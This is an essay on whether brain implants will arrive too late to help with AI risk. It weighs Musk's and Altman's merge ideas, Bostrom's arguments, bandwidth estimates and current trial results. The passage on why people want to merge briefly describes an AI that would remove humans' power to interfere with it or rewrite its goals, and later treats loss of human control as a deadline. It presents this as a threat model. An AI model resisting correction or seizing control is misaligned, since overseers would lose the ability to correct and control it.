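# The argument that brain-computer interfaces will arrive too late to matter for AI risk

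## Merging with AI through brain implants, and what arriving in time would mean

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that records brain activity, stimulates the brain, or both, and exchanges signals with a computer. Companies that implant BCIs have so far worked mainly with people who have lost the use of their limbs or their speech. Some technologists, including the entrepreneur Elon Musk and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, suggest that if artificial intelligence is going to surpass human intelligence, people should join their brains to it.

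According to the lateness argument, merging with AI cannot be the answer to the danger it poses, because implants able to improve a healthy mind will come well after AI has become dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave reasons for doubting brain implants in *Superintelligence* (2014), and sceptics still cite them. The argument depends on whether AI becomes dangerous before such implants arrive, and neither date has an obvious definition.

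### What the devices do

Noland Arbaugh has been quadriplegic since an accident in 2016. In January 2024 he became the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, Musk's BCI company. *The Merge*, Vance's cover story for LIFE magazine, describes the operation. A surgeon removed a circular piece of Arbaugh's skull, and a robot then sewed very fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, which controls movement. The electrodes lie right against the neurons and pick up their electrical signals. A device the size of a quarter sends these signals wirelessly to a computer, and software turns them into cursor movements, so Arbaugh can move the cursor by thinking of where it should go.

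An implant like this only sends information out of the brain, so Arbaugh still receives the computer's output through his eyes and ears. Reading brain signals from outside the head is harder because bone and skin weaken the electrical signals before they reach a sensor. Most companies in the field put electrodes inside the head for this reason, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026).

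Writing to the brain means stimulating neurons so that the person perceives, feels or learns something. Cochlear implants already do a simple version of this by stimulating the auditory nerve of deaf people. Tim Urban's 2017 Wait But Why essay on Musk's plans, *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, gives the more fanciful example of a birdwatcher whose infrared camera sends the positions of nearby birds straight to the brain, as a new sense.

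Some of what people want from a BCI only requires the device to read from the brain. R&D World quotes Altman saying that he would like to think something and have ChatGPT respond, and that maybe he wants the link "read-only". ChatGPT's reply would still come through a screen or speaker, no faster than he can read or listen. For the AI's conclusions to appear in the mind as thoughts, the device would also have to write to the brain.

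Therapy restores a lost function, while enhancement raises a healthy person's mental abilities above their normal level. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles, who used an implant on his own every day for two years, spoke through it with 99% accuracy and worked full time. The implant restored his ability to speak but did not raise his mental abilities above their normal level.

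Urban and the author Ramez Naam worked out four levels of access that enhancement might eventually give people to knowledge stored online. At the lowest level, a person asks for a fact and sees the text in their mind's eye, which Urban admits is what he already does with a search engine, except inside his head. At the second, the person recalls the fact as they would a memory. At the third, they can no longer tell whether a fact came from the network or from their own brain. At the highest, they understand what they downloaded and have opinions about *Moby Dick* as if they had read it. Naam thought all four were possible given enough time, but expected the highest to take very long, if it ever came.

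### Why join a brain to an AI

The case for merging starts from a fear of losing control. People dominate other species because they are more intelligent, and as Urban points out in Wait But Why, much of the harm they do to animals involves no hatred. It happens because the animals are in the way or live next to an unrelated project. A superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every field, might harm people in the same way if its goals differed from theirs. Researchers call the task of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend "alignment", and nobody has done it for a system more intelligent than its makers.

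A failure could also be hard to repair. niplav gives the usual reason in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, a 2021 essay that collects arguments on both sides. If an AI system is trying to achieve a goal as fully as it can, a human who can interfere with its actions or rewrite its goal makes full success less likely. The system therefore has a reason to remove the human's power, almost whatever the goal is. This argument assumes an AI that maximizes something, as niplav acknowledges. Urban concedes that no one knows what will happen, but the proposal to merge requires only a risk large enough to be worth preparing for.

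Musk's plan, as he explained it to Urban, depends on bandwidth, the rate at which information passes between a person and a machine. Someone typing on a phone with two thumbs sends information extremely slowly by a computer's standards. Musk argues that if the link stays that slow, the AI will act independently of people because they are too slow to talk to, and that the more separate it is, the more likely it is to turn on them. With a fast enough link, he thinks, the AI would become a "tertiary layer" of the brain, added to the limbic system (roughly, the source of hunger and fear) and the cortex, where most deliberate thinking happens. Just as a hungry person says "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry", someone whose AI layer solved a problem would feel that they had solved it themselves.

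Musk also wants such a layer to be available to anyone who wants it, so that "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes" decide about the future together. He worries about both AI that nobody controls and a small group monopolizing AI, and many people with comparable powers could keep one another in check.

It is less clear how merging with AI would protect anyone than why people might want it to. Urban objected that a computer would still think vastly faster than the person attached to it. Musk agreed that more bandwidth would not solve every problem, but called it "directionally correct". niplav finds the comparison with the limbic system imperfect because the limbic system isn't a more intelligent optimizer than the cortex with different goals. This reverses the roles, since the cortex corresponds to the AI in Musk's comparison. The objection still holds with the roles corrected, because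 the cortex and limbic system evolved together in one body and live or die with it, while an AI system has no such tie to the person it is plugged into.

There is also no agreed account of what merging would involve. niplav looked for a public write-up, found none, and sketched some possibilities. The AI could take its values from signals in a human brain, human thinking could replace the parts of the AI most likely to go wrong, such as long-term planning, or the human could overrule the AI's choices directly. niplav thinks most proposals amount to people and computers exchanging information faster.

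Musk, the best-known advocate of merging with AI, agrees with his critics that the interface has to come in time, but he expected it sooner than they did. He told Urban that he had passed over genetic enhancement because a human takes twenty years to grow up and "we just don't have that amount of time". He also warned against developing superintelligence "too far before" a merged interface exists. In 2017 he predicted that people with no disability would be using the devices in about eight to ten years, or between 2025 and 2027, depending on regulators and on how well the devices worked in patients. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don't Believe It* said at the time that this was not going to happen, and Naam told Urban that people might not get implants for reasons other than disability for 50 years. In October 2026, near the end of the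 period Musk had predicted, Infobae counted only about a hundred people in the world with an implanted BCI, all of them through clinical trials. At least 21 of them had Neuralink's.

### From Altman's essay to Merge Labs

In *The Merge*, an essay from the same year as Urban's, Altman argued that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". Without one, he foresaw humans starting digital intelligence off and then fading into a side branch of evolution. He reported that most guesses in Silicon Valley for the year humans would either merge with AI or be surpassed fell between 2025 and 2075.

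Altman used the word "merge" much more loosely than Musk did. He thought the merge had already begun, with phones that direct people's days and feeds that set their moods, and that it might end with electrodes in the brain or with everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. Merging in this sense can't be late, because it is already under way, but it gives people no protection they don't already have. The lateness argument is about merging through a brain interface.

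Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs, in a personal capacity, to build a brain-computer interface. His co-founders are the entrepreneurs Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig and the researchers Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman. The company launched on 15 January 2026 with $252 million, according to Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026). Infobae reported that the investors included OpenAI, Altman, the investment firm Bain Capital and Gabe Newell, a co-founder of the games company Valve. Merge Labs does not appear to have a prototype yet, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture*.

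OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) justifies the investment on grounds of usefulness. According to the announcement, BCIs will offer a "natural, human-centered way for anyone to seamlessly interact with AI", and the new company's mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability, agency and experience. OpenAI will also work with Merge Labs on AI models for the research. The announcement contains nothing about protecting people from AI, which had been the point in 2017. Blania came nearest to it in an interview with the founders, Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. He had been thinking about the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most mental work), possibly very soon, and became convinced that a device to help people use it was "equally important as AGI itself", because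 it would make the technology meaningful to them. Bloomberg described a harsher expectation among investors, that AI will become so advanced that people will be willing, and perhaps compelled, to augment their brains.

The founders openly acknowledge that their work is at an early stage, and Blania told Core Memory that it would probably take many years. They want to use ultrasound, which reaches centimetres into the brain where today's electrodes reach a few millimetres, together with proteins that would make the activity of neurons easier for ultrasound to detect. Trials on patients come before any product for the public. Norman added that restoration and augmentation "live on a continuum", since technology that restores a function today could create new functions later. That is plausible for the hardware, but it is little help in predicting dates, because a patient gains from a device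 that recovers part of what they lost, while a healthy person gains only from one that outperforms the abilities and gadgets they already have.

niplav distinguishes three ways a BCI might help with AI risk, using a division that the philosopher Robert Long set out in 2021 and adapted from an unpublished draft by the researchers Borg and Sandberg. A BCI might enhance human intelligence, so that people are better at dealing with AI. It might merge humans with AI systems. Or it might aid alignment techniques by supplying brain data that helps an AI learn what people value. Enhancement and merging, at least in their ambitious forms, require writing to the brain as well as reading from it. Alignment aid might need only reading, so it might be ready much sooner.

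### Two ladders

"Brain interfaces have arrived" can mean at least five things, and each is harder to reach than the one before:

1. A working device in a patient, usually in a trial.
2. An approved therapy, which doctors can offer outside trials.
3. Real enhancement: a healthy person gets a mental advantage that a screen and keyboard could not give.
4. Use by a few key people, such as alignment researchers or those who decide what AI companies and governments do.
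5. Use by many, meaning millions or billions.

The order isn't strict, since a healthy volunteer could in principle get an enhancing implant before any regulator had approved it as a therapy. Still, the news about BCIs concerns working devices in patients, while the hopes about AI concern real enhancement and wide use. "Useful arrival" will mean the date when enough of the right people have an interface that gives healthy users a mental advantage they could not get from a screen and keyboard. How many people are enough depends on the plan. Musk's system of mutual checks needs many users, but a plan to make alignment researchers cleverer could need only a few key people, so the same device could arrive in time for the second plan and too late for the first.

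The deadline is the date after which better human thinking can no longer change how advanced AI turns out. niplav briefly mentions a similar idea, an "AI point of no return". Nobody can observe such a date directly, so people who argue about timing commonly use one of four other events in its place.

Automated AI research, in which AI systems do most of the work of designing their successors, is usually the earliest of the four. Progress may then become too fast for people to follow, but their thinking still affects the outcome as long as they choose what the systems work on. AGI is the most convenient stand-in because so many forecasters give dates for it, but reaching human level across most mental work doesn't by itself determine who is in charge. Loss of human control fits the definition best but is the hardest to forecast. It might precede AGI, follow it by decades, or never happen.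 Superintelligence, which Musk named, is the latest of the four on most accounts. It is too late a deadline if people lose control before it arrives, though people who still have control then may have some choices left to make.

Enhanced people also need time to use their advantage. They have to recover from any surgery, learn the device, do the work, and persuade others to act on it. Call the date of useful arrival *A*, this working time *W* and the deadline *D*. An interface is in time only if

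*A* + *W* < *D*.

An implant that reaches the right people a month before the deadline is late for nearly every purpose.

Suppose that a year before AGI, a hundred healthy people have an implant that gives them a real mental advantage. That number is realistic, since about a hundred people have an implanted BCI of any kind now. It is too few for Musk's plan, because a hundred people with implants can't keep the rest of the world in check. The effect on alignment research depends on who the users are. A trial that recruits ordinary volunteers will include few people who work on AI. If all hundred were alignment researchers and the implant doubled what each could do, they would add a hundred researcher-years of work before AGI, minus the months they spent on surgery and training. That could matter, particularly if humans stay in control for some years after AGI arrives. But as niplav notes,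 people who make AI more capable would want the same implants, and their gains could cancel out the benefit.

Or suppose the implant comes five years after AGI, while people still control the AI systems they have built. By the definition above it may well be in time, because human decisions still affect the outcome, though it would be late if AGI were the deadline. To show that enhancing implants will come too late, one therefore has to argue not only that AGI will come first, but also that people will lose control, or at least the chance to influence events, soon afterward. However, an implant that arrives after AGI has to offer an advantage over using a screen and keyboard to access a machine that can do most mental work.

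A device might also arrive early but only speed up typing. Being able to work a computer at all is a great gain for Arbaugh, but a healthy person would get only a better keyboard, which doesn't count as useful arrival. niplav argues that speed alone helps little with AI because a person at a keyboard can already do everything that a person with an interface could do, such as inspecting a system or giving it feedback, only more slowly. If the interface makes people twice as good at supervising AI, the benefit is gone once the AI is twice as capable. The lowest of Naam's levels, search results in the mind's eye, has the same weakness. Musk would reply that an increase of several orders of magnitude differs in kind from a faster keyboard, and perhaps it does. But he would then have to say how fast an interface must be to create a shared mind, and he gave Urban no figure.

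### The argument in steps

The lateness argument concerns enhancement and merging. It leaves alignment aid aside, since a device can collect brain data without improving anyone's mind. Set out in full, it runs:

1. Advanced AI may escape human control or otherwise turn out very badly, and there is a deadline after which better human thinking can no longer change the outcome.
2. Enhancing people, or merging them with AI, can reduce this risk only if useful arrival comes before the deadline and leaves enough time to act.
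3. Useful arrival is many years away, because today's devices restore functions to patients and are far from improving a healthy mind, let alone the minds of enough of the right people.
4. On present trends, the deadline will come sooner than that.
5. Nothing likely to happen in the meantime will reverse the order, whether faster progress on interfaces (including progress due to AI) or slower progress on AI.

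Conclusion: brain-computer interfaces will probably arrive too late to reduce the risk from advanced AI by enhancing people or by merging them with AI.

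## The argument in Superintelligence

The best-known case for premise 3, that useful interfaces are many years away, takes up about four pages in the second chapter of Bostrom's book. The chapter compares several routes to superintelligence, including AI, computer copies of human brains, genetic selection and brain interfaces. Bostrom forecasts that people are unlikely to use the interfaces widely as enhancements "any time soon". He also makes a dominance claim, that an interface good enough to make someone vastly more intelligent would have to contain an AI that could do the same work outside the head. Better hardware could overturn the forecast, but the dominance claim is meant to hold however good the hardware gets.

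### What an implant has to be worth

Bostrom begins with the medical risks of putting electrodes in the brain. They can cause infection and bleeding, slip out of place, and impair the patient's thinking. His main example is the implant for Parkinson's disease, a very simple device that sends a current into the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain. He describes a video of a patient slumped motionless in a chair who stands up and performs a pirouette once the current is switched on. But in a 2006 study he cites by Smeding and colleagues, patients with such implants did worse than controls on verbal fluency, selective attention, colour naming and verbal memory, and reported more cognitive complaints.

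Someone who can't get out of a chair may well accept the risks of surgery. Bostrom argues that a healthy person would need to gain some "very substantial enhancement" from the operation. The risks therefore raise the benefit an implant must offer, but they don't show that healthy people will never accept one. They also depend on the device. The risks of a stimulator deep in the brain of someone with a degenerative disease are weak evidence about electrodes a few millimetres into a healthy cortex, and weaker still about the ultrasound that Merge Labs wants to use. A device that needed no surgery would remove this premise altogether, though so far devices outside the skull have picked up much poorer signals.

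Bostrom's next premise is that enhancement is far harder than therapy. An engineer who builds a therapeutic device knows what it has to treat, such as a severed nerve, a cochlea that no longer works, or a brain area that needs exciting or calming. Nobody has a comparable specification for a more intelligent brain. Bostrom also requires that the increase in intelligence be of a kind "that could not be more readily attained by other means". An implant that gave its owner perfect arithmetic would not meet this standard, because a pocket calculator already does that.

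The usual objection is that there is no sharp line between therapy and enhancement. Norman of Merge Labs places them on a continuum, and a treatment for attention disorders might also improve attention in people who have no disorder. Bostrom gives a better example than his critics do. In experiments on rats, an implant took signals from a dozen or two electrodes in one part of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, and passed them to a similar number of neurons in another part. Its processor had learned to distinguish the firing patterns for "left lever" and "right lever". When researchers blocked the natural connection between the two areas, the implant restored the rat's memory. It could also raise the rat's performance above normal by sending an especially clear version of the correct pattern.

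Here the same device was both therapy and enhancement, and Bostrom grants that this route is "not entirely without promise". But he doubts that the method would scale to more than two memories or to parts of the brain with more complex wiring, and he suspects hidden drawbacks, such as trouble unlearning a memory when the world changes. He also asks whether the rats would still have benefited if they could have used pen and paper, which is the hardest question for advocates of enhancement. The continuum between therapy and enhancement makes it likely that some therapeutic implant will one day improve on normal function in a laboratory task, but a useful implant would have to outperform a healthy person who has a notebook, a phone and now an AI model.

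### Eyes, ears and hands

Bostrom thinks healthy people could get most of what an implant might offer by using an ordinary computer, at far less risk and expense. For input, he points to the retina, which sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) explains that this figure comes from scaling an estimate up to the roughly one million output cells of a human retina. That is about ten bits per second for each cell, and the total is comparable to an Ethernet connection.

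Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, calculate a higher upper limit of 100 million bits per second. They assume two bits for each electrical pulse and 50 pulses per second from each cell, a rate that only very strong stimuli produce. Either number is high enough for Bostrom's argument. People already have a fast connection into the brain, and the visual cortex behind it is very good at extracting meaning from what arrives.

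However, someone reading English absorbs only 28 to 45 bits per second, according to Zheng and Meister's table, a few hundred thousand times less than Bostrom's figure for the retina. Bostrom concludes that the bottleneck is where the brain makes sense of the data, so faster input would change little. An enthusiast for implants could instead conclude that a device should bypass the eyes and deliver the meaning directly.

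The retina also doesn't help with output, which Musk complained about when he described people typing with two thumbs. A fast typist produces about 10 bits per second, so the channel out of the brain is roughly a million times narrower than the channel in. In the experiments Bostrom knew of, paralysed patients spelled out a few words per minute. He could imagine a much better implant that picked up inner speech from Broca's area, a region involved in producing language. For a healthy user, though, it would do the same job as a microphone with speech-recognition software, which requires no neurosurgery and can be replaced when a better model comes out.

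Speech implants have improved greatly since 2014, but a healthy person can already speak into a microphone. That is an adequate substitute for an implant only if speech roughly keeps up with thought. If people think thousands of times faster than they speak, Musk's argument for a faster interface has some merit.

### How fast people think

Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, whether the person is perceiving, remembering or acting. Their method is to count only the differences that matter to the task. An expert typist manages 120 words per minute, or two per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives

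2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

How hard the typist strikes the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

To check whether slow fingers limit how fast people put out information, Zheng and Meister looked for tasks in which people mainly take it in. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second, and another who memorized 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in about 5. People therefore seem to take in information about as fast as they put it out with their hands.

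The figure of 10 bits per second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister's table ranges from about 5 to as many as 50, for recognizing objects. It lists speech at 39, an average over 17 languages, while *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) puts English conversation at about 13 because it accounts for how context helps a listener predict the next word. Even if an implant took someone from the typist's 10 to the top of the table, the fivefold gain would be useful but nowhere near what a shared mind would seem to need. A typical American home downloads at 262 million bits per second, according to The New York Times (2024). Meister told the newspaper, "If you actually try to put numbers to it, we are incredibly slow." Scientific American concluded that Musk would probably be disappointed if he got his interface.

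Zheng and Meister use an experiment on kittens to address whether the brain could be learning much more than people can report. The kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, which reorganized part of their visual cortex. If they learned perfectly that edges now came within a 40-degree range instead of the full 180, they acquired log₂(180/40), or about two bits. There was little to learn in that case, so the experiment doesn't rule out that people absorb richer material without noticing. But it does make exposure to large amounts of data look like a poor way to teach a brain.

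Neuroscientists have also disputed the estimate in print. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* summarizes a comment by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who accept that the limit appears to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. They argue that such control engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of the information a person handles. Paradromics, which develops implants and so has an interest in the answer, likewise objects that complex movement involves continuous, many-sided feedback that the figure of 10 bits per second leaves out. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the company's chief executive, Matt Angle, puts the bottleneck at under 50 bits per second, the top of the range in Zheng and Meister's table.

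The objection about movement matters a great deal to a patient who wants to control a robotic arm smoothly. It matters little for merging with AI, because deciding whether an AI system is deceiving its users, or what it should be allowed to do, takes deliberate thought.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, applies the estimate directly to BCIs and expects real gains at first, then diminishing ones. Richer recordings reduce errors and bypass damaged nerves, even when the final message contains only tens of bits per second. After that, the user still has to form the next thought and confirm that a decoded thought is one they mean to express, since a word can be active in the brain as one of several candidates or as something the person would rather not say. Jiang leaves open the possibility of a faster inner stream, because all existing measurements come from people using natural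 bodies. This possibility is the strongest remaining support for Musk's view. The memory champions are evidence against a faster stream, though they too had to remember what they saw and report it later.

Bits per second measure how many choices a person makes, not how good those choices are. A brilliant mathematician may well type no faster than a mediocre one, and an implant that made people's choices better without making them more frequent would leave the rate at 10 bits per second. The estimate therefore supports Bostrom on the speed of thought, but it doesn't rule out an implant that would make people wiser or more inventive.

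### An interface that would have to be an AI

Bostrom argues that speeding up thought itself would require upgrading all the neural machinery that makes sense of incoming data, and that this includes almost all of the brain. The device would then be a "whole brain prosthesis", which he regards as another name for AGI. He writes that "a computer might as well have a metal casing as one of bone", so anyone able to build such a device could skip the operation.

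Some people hope that interfaces could send meanings straight into the brain, so that nothing needs interpreting. Bostrom replies that brains do not store concepts in a common format. Which neurons come to represent a concept depends on a person's experiences and on chance, so a pattern copied from one brain would mean nothing in another. People already use language to translate between brains. For an interface to do this instead, it would have to read and write perhaps billions of neurons and match the patterns in real time. He thinks this is probably an "AI-complete" problem, one as hard as building general AI, because anyone who understood the brain that well could build an AI on the same principles.

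Jiang makes a related point about skills. A pianist's cortical activity fits that pianist's hands, muscles and hearing, so a recipient with a different body would still have to practise. But Jiang sets aside writing facts and abstract concepts into the brain, which is what Urban and Naam had in mind with *Moby Dick*.

Another hope is that the brain would learn to interpret signals from an implant, as an infant's brain learns to interpret signals from the eyes. Bostrom accepts that it might, but asks why people would not instead present the same information to the eyes as pictures or to the ears as sound, and let the brain learn from that.

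These replies are good, but the step to a whole-brain prosthesis is too quick. Even if thinking uses almost all of the brain, one part may hold up the others. If so, a device that improved that part could help a great deal without being anything like a general AI. niplav mentions working memory as a candidate, with people holding about eleven items in mind at once instead of about seven. The rat implant was a crude device of this kind. Zheng and Meister find no satisfactory explanation of why the part of the brain that controls behaviour is so slow, so nobody can currently identify a single bottleneck to fix, but Bostrom can't rule one out either.

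The claim that translation between brains is AI-complete is also weaker than it was. It depends on engineers needing to understand the neural code before they can use it, but the software in recent implants learns the mapping from examples. Jiang cites systems that reconstruct the meaning of language that people hear or imagine, and building them did not require general AI. However, these systems only read from the brain, and writing an unfamiliar idea into it is probably much harder.

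A further objection is that humans and machines working together may outperform either alone for a while, as teams of chess players and programs once did. In the discussion under *SRG 4*, an online reading group's 2014 summary of the chapter, one commenter argued that a team of people with steadily improving AI has no upper limit to its intelligence. Another replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. Both could be right, but that wouldn't strengthen the case for brain interfaces, because a chess player using a laptop is already such a team. An implant would help only where the transfer of information between person and machine limits the team, as it might in very fast chess.

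Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, reached a similar conclusion in his 2008 chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He argued that brains are hard to upgrade because they did not evolve to be upgraded. He wrote that building a 747 from scratch is difficult, but easier than modifying a living bird, step by step, until it is as large and fast as a 747, without killing it. He admitted that the comparison addressed an extreme case, and it is not an argument against modest improvements, such as a bird that flies a little further.

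Yudkowsky's reasoning is closer to the lateness argument than Bostrom's is. Yudkowsky argues that people can't simply choose the path to superintelligence that sounds most reassuring, because some technologies are likely to arrive before others. His reasoning depends on AI being easier to build than brain upgrades, whereas Bostrom's point about the metal casing would apply even if both arrived on the same day. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both expected that upgrading a mind would require a deep understanding of how minds work. Developers have since built very capable AI systems while understanding little of what goes on inside them, which weakens that assumption but makes AI's early arrival look more likely.

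### Which premises support which conclusion

The forecast and the dominance claim depend on different parts of the chapter:

| Premise | Forecast: no wide use as enhancement soon | Dominance: an interface that good presupposes the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery is risky | Supports it | No bearing |
| Enhancement is harder than therapy | Supports it | No bearing |
| Eyes, ears and hands already provide most of the benefits | Supports it | Helps, by leaving only devices that do some of the thinking |
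| The retina carries nearly 10 million bits per second | Supports it on the input side | Helps in the same way |
| More input does not speed up thought | Supports it | Essential |
| A device that upgraded the rest of the brain would be a general AI | Not needed | Essential |

The forecast is more robust than the dominance claim because it can hold even if one of its premises fails. If ultrasound made surgery unnecessary, healthy people would still want to know what the device gave them that their phones did not. The dominance claim needs both of its last two premises to be true, and one successful device that relieved a single bottleneck would refute it.

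Bostrom gives no date for brain interfaces, though he estimates one for genetic enhancement in the same chapter. He allows five to ten years to learn enough for effective selection among embryos, ten for the practice to spread, and twenty to twenty-five for the children to grow up and start work. He concludes that genetic enhancement is unlikely to matter much before the middle of the century. He says only that interfaces are unlikely to be widely used as enhancements "any time soon". That prediction has held up for twelve years, with about a hundred implanted people in the world, all of them in trials. But it would have held up equally well if enhancing implants were now five years away or fifty, so nobody can use it to work out whether *A* + *W* < *D*.

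The dominance claim better supports the argument that interfaces will arrive too late, because it gives an order of arrival without needing dates. If Bostrom is right, an interface that greatly raises intelligence can't come before AGI, however fast neuroscience advances. Such an interface would therefore be too late for anyone who treats AGI as the deadline. If people stay in control for some years after AGI, it could still arrive in time, though Bostrom would presumably call an interface built with AGI's help unnecessary.

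### Superintelligence and alignment are different questions

In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser, who then worked on AI governance at the funder Open Philanthropy, responded to Musk's declaration that Neuralink existed to help with alignment. According to niplav, he cited Bostrom's second chapter for reasons to think brain interfaces were unlikely to help. niplav complains that the chapter is about reaching superintelligence through such interfaces, and doesn't cover whether the result would be aligned or easy to align.

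Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* is about whether brain-computer interfaces could produce superintelligence, so someone could accept it and still think that interfaces would make AI safer. He concludes that they "look unlikely as a source of superintelligence". Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, likewise reads the early chapters as a survey of possible pathways and a defence of AI as the most plausible one.

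Some of the reasoning in *Superintelligence* also applies to whether implants could help with alignment. They can't help if nobody wants them, so the forecast about demand is relevant. The evidence on the speed of thought is relevant too, because Musk's plan relies on a faster link between person and machine.

Bostrom's point about the metal casing does not apply to Musk's aim. If the aim is just to have a superintelligence somewhere, an AI in a box is as good as one in a skull, and cheaper. But Musk wanted to keep people inside the system that makes the decisions, so it matters a great deal whether a human is attached. Bostrom shows that the human part would contribute little of the intelligence. Whether it could still contribute the goals is an alignment question that the chapter does not address.

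An enhancement can also be useful without producing a superintelligence. An implant that made alignment researchers somewhat better at their work would fall short of the standard in chapter 2 but might meet niplav's. Bostrom makes the same point about genetic and other biological methods in that chapter, writing that "even comparatively moderate enhancements of biological cognition could have important consequences", and he returns to their effect on AI risk in chapter 14. He never explains why a moderate enhancement from an implant would be less useful. His case against such an implant has to rest on surgery, the difficulty of improving a healthy brain and competition from ordinary computers, all of which depend on how good the devices are.

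## How far implants are from enhancing a healthy mind

No trial has used a brain implant to raise a healthy person's mental abilities above normal. Developers recruit only patients and judge a device by how much lost function it restores. Several companies and university groups have reached the first of the five stages of arrival, a working device in a patient. Neuralink has just begun a formal attempt at the second, an approved therapy.

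On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would let it start a "pivotal" trial, the larger study the FDA requires before a company can sell a device. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) quotes the company as having "30+ participants" so far, compared with 21 in January. People with ALS may be eligible for the trial. *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) notes that the implant remains experimental and that the company has not announced how many people will take part or how long the trial will run.

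The second stage can take longer than planned. Neuralink's rival Synchron avoids brain surgery by passing a mesh tube up the jugular vein until it rests over the area that controls movement. Ten people received its first version. In 2026 the company began a trial of a second version, then paused it because the cable that carries signals from the implant performed poorly, according to Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026), citing Wired. Synchron said it had found no safety problem.

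### What patients can do with an implant

The best-documented user is the man with ALS who works full time through his implant. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) followed him for nearly two years in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*. He has 256 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. When he tries to speak, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he intends, and a language model finds the most likely words in a vocabulary of 125,000. He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present and produced almost two million words, at an average of 56 words per minute.

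His accuracy of over 99% comes from tests in which he tried to voice sentences shown on a screen, at about 31 words per minute. Mouthing the words silently was less tiring and raised his speed to about 50 words per minute, but lowered his accuracy to 96.5%. In everyday use, he rated 53% of his sentences as correct straight away, corrected another 13% and rated 26% as mostly correct. Before he can start each day, someone has to spend about 20 minutes connecting cables to his head and switching on the computers.

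Other groups have recorded higher speeds with many more errors. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a review of implants, lists a system that reached a median of 78 words per minute but got a quarter of the words wrong. Typing is slower. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes a participant who typed 22 words per minute by attempting finger movements and got 1.6% of the words wrong. Neuralink claims up to 40 words per minute from imagined finger movements, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a digest of the company's announcements. Neuralink's goal for speech is 140 words per minute, which Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) describes as conversational speed.

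Researchers measure cursor control in bits per second, based on how quickly and accurately a user selects targets on a screen. Card's participant managed 2.90. Neuralink says that one of its participants passed 10 within his first week, slightly more than the 8 to 10 it gives for an able-bodied person with a mouse. These scores depend heavily on the test. In *Chronically Stable, High‐Resolution Micro‐Electrocorticographic Brain‐Computer Interfaces for Real‐Time Motor Decoding*, one person with electrodes on the surface of the brain peaked at 1.13 bits per second when choosing among eight targets and at 4.15 when choosing among 255. Neuralink's figures also call for some caution. *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms* notes that most of the information about the company's trials comes from registrations and company posts rather than peer-reviewed reports.

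| Task | University trials | Neuralink's own figures | Able-bodied people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Card and colleagues: 56 words per minute | None published | About 140 words per minute |
| Typing | Brown University: 22 words per minute | Up to 40 words per minute | 120 words per minute for an expert |
| Cursor | Card and colleagues: 2.90 bits per second | Over 10 bits per second | 8 to 10 bits per second |

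Moving a cursor is the only task in the table where an implant has matched ordinary hands, and for a healthy person the implant would do no more than a good mouse does. In August 2024 Musk predicted that "in the next year or two" someone with an implant would outperform a professional video game player because of faster reactions (Fortune, 2024). Those two years have passed, and the best cursor speed Neuralink has announced is still close to that of a mouse.

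Paradromics advertises a much higher rate for its implant, more than 200 bits per second, but that benchmark measures how much information the hardware can collect. No patient has communicated at close to that rate, and none will if Zheng and Meister are right about the speed of thought.

Recent demonstrations have mostly given patients more things to control. In July 2026 Neuralink showed a participant driving an electric wheelchair. 钛媒体's *420亿估值背后* (2026) treats this as evidence of feasibility in a field still in early clinical research. In November a participant who can't speak phoned his wife in a synthetic voice and gave orders to Grok, the AI model from Musk's company xAI. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) reports that Neuralink tested these features with one person and has released no data on their speed or accuracy.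 The man was doing what other people do when they talk to their phones, so connecting his brain to an AI agent was less of a step toward merging the two than it sounds.

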